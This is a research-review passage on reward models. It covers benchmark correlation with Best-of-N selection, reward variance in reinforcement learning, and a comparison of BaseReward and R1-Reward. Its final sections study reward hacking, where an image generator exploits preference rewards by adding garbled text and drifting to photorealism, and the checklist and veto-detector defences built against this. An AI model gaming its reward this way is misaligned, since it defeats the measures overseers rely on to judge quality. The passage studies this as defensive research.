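The judges in Li, Wei and colleagues' study were also generative models, and the questions had definite answers. A capable model can solve such a question itself and pick the candidate answer that matches its own, so general ability raises both its benchmark score and its usefulness. A reward model with a linear head cannot do this, and the method helps less with captions. With only six judges, a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.99.

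Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also report in *RewardBench 2* that, for text, scores on their benchmark correlate strongly with Best-of-N results. The benchmark's format resembles selection more closely than most because the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Most of the prompts are also new. Still, a small drop in benchmark accuracy doesn't always mean worse selection. When Fein and colleagues removed length bias from five text reward models, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems, with the reward models choosing among 64 answers, rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

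### What reinforcement learning needs besides accuracy

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, so a reward model that ranks them perfectly is ideal. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences between their rewards. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that even a reward model that ranks answers perfectly can train a policy arbitrarily slowly.

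The important quantity is reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the answers the policy is likely to write. Suppose a policy tends to write four answers to a prompt, and their true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D.

| | A | B | C | D | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 4 of 6 | 0.097 |

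Both models pick A in Best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, the first hardly distinguishes A from D, so it gives the policy little reason to change. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

variance^(−1/3).

The variances here differ by a factor of 775, so this minimum time is about nine times as long with the first model.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a small text model, Pythia-2.8B, as the policy with each of six reward models. They used a stronger reward model in place of human judgment. Five of the six were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had compressed its scores into a narrow range. It improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did.

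After one pass through the data, the policy's true improvement correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the policy's own answers at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative correlation is partly an artefact of including the compressed model.

Accuracy still matters, especially in longer runs. With an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off earlier and sometimes fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for the higher scores to mean better answers.

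It also matters whose answers are used to measure a reward model's accuracy. A reward model trained only on other models' answers was right on 76.2% of pairs from those models and 58.7% of pairs from the policy. One trained only on the policy's answers was right on 63.0% and 66.0%, respectively. A standard benchmark would favour the first, but Razin and colleagues found that reward models of that kind worked poorly for training policies. Li, Fan and colleagues used a different approach and reached much the same conclusion about Best-of-N.

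GRPO should weaken the effect of low reward variance, because it rescales the rewards within each group. But rescaling amplifies random errors in the scores as much as real differences. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold with GRPO.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

Reward variance depends on the policy's answers, so a reward model that trains one policy well can be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models and found that the best one depended on the policy being trained.

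Malik and colleagues found that results can get significantly worse when the reward model and the policy are not built from the same base model. A developer who picks the top reward model on a leaderboard may therefore do worse than one who trains a lower-scoring reward model from the policy's base model.

The reason is unclear. A reward model may favour the style of related models, but Fein and colleagues' data show little sign of that. Both findings also come from text. Omni-RRM's Best-of-5 test used a closely related policy, so if the same pattern holds for multimodal models, the gains may be larger than they would be with an unrelated policy.

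### BaseReward and R1-Reward as training signals

Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared their scalar model, BaseReward, with the generative R1-Reward by using both in reinforcement learning. Neither is clearly better on benchmarks, since BaseReward leads on VL-RewardBench and R1-Reward on Multimodal RewardBench. The team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which generated eight answers per prompt. Every prompt had a known answer, so they could also test a simple rule that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

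| Reward used in training | Hallucination | MMBench | MMStar | LLaVA-Wild | WildVision | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.1 | 77.7 | 54.7 | 82.3 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| R1-Reward | 44.9 | 78.1 | 55.7 | 82.7 | 51.4 | 61.2 |
| BaseReward | 45.4 | 78.0 | 56.3 | 84.0 | 54.0 | 60.9 |
| Correct-answer rule | 46.3 | 77.6 | 55.7 | 80.3 | 46.4 | 63.1 |
| Rule and BaseReward | 47.5 | 78.6 | 56.9 | 85.0 | 54.0 | 64.3 |

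R1-Reward was slightly ahead of BaseReward on MMBench and MathVista, although Zhang, Yang and colleagues write that BaseReward was superior on all the benchmarks. BaseReward's average lead across all nine measures, including three that the table omits, was 0.8 points. They report no repeated runs, so a lead that small could be luck. BaseReward has a clearer practical advantage, because much of the training time with R1-Reward went to waiting for written judgments.

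Both reward models left the policy slightly worse at mathematics than before. The rule improved its mathematics results but worsened those on the two conversational tests, LLaVA-Wild and WildVision. The combination gives 1 for a correct answer and otherwise converts BaseReward's score to a number between 0 and 1. It had the best or joint-best result on every measure in the table. A developer with answer keys for some prompts probably gains more from using them than from switching between these two reward models.

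### When the policy exploits the reward

Best-of-N can only select from answers the policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes. If the reward model scores some feature too highly, training will produce more of that feature, which researchers call reward hacking. This adds to the problem seen with *HPSv3++*, where training made a generator's images increasingly alike.

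*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with image generators. Most of the team works at Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where people vote between two images. They trained a scalar reward model on about 5 million of these votes, then used it to train FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight generator. The reward kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then declined. The same thing happened with PickScore, an older public reward model.

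Both reward models learned from human votes, so careful human labelling doesn't prevent exploitation. Votes mostly reflect an image's overall appeal and contain little information about whether it includes every object the user asked for.

The team added two rewards based on checklists. One uses about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt to check whether the image contains what the user requested. The other penalises unwanted additions, but only for prompts that call for strict adherence. For example, a request for a country road in an Impressionist style allows for a few flowers, and penalising them would make the images bare.

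Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the resulting generator and found two recurring problems. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt named another style. They built a detector for each problem. The photorealism detector compares the new image with one from the original generator, because it is hard to tell from a single image whether the style has drifted.

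The detectors work as a veto. If one finds a violation, the preference reward becomes

safeguarded reward = min(preference reward, 0).

Suppose an image for a storybook prompt looks like a photograph, and it has a preference reward of 1.2 and a checklist reward of −0.2, for a total of 1.0. The veto removes the preference reward, leaving −0.2. An image that passes the detectors gets no extra reward, so the policy can't raise its reward just by learning to pass them.

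This design made a large difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared images from each trained generator with images from the original.

| Rewards used to train FLUX.2-dev | Win rate with Arena's reward model | Win rate with PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and both checklists | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The same, with detectors as an extra reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| The same, with detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
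| Average of the second and fourth generators' weights | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The veto alone did not raise the win rate above that of the checklists. It helped when the team averaged the weights of the generators trained with and without it, which tend to fail on different prompts. Each figure comes from the best of five checkpoints in a single training run, chosen on the same prompts used to measure the win rate, so the win rates are probably a little high.

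Human votes on Arena's leaderboard support the main result. The averaged generator scored 1202, compared with 1133 for the original. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The version without detectors scored 1190, so most of the improvement came from the checklists.

Qwen3.6-27B was the backbone of Arena's reward model, and it also answered the checklist questions and ran the detectors. If it misses a flaw in one role, it may well miss it in the others. Ban and colleagues found the two exploits by hand and then designed the detectors. A new reward model or a longer training run could produce exploits that neither detector covers, so someone still has to look at the images.
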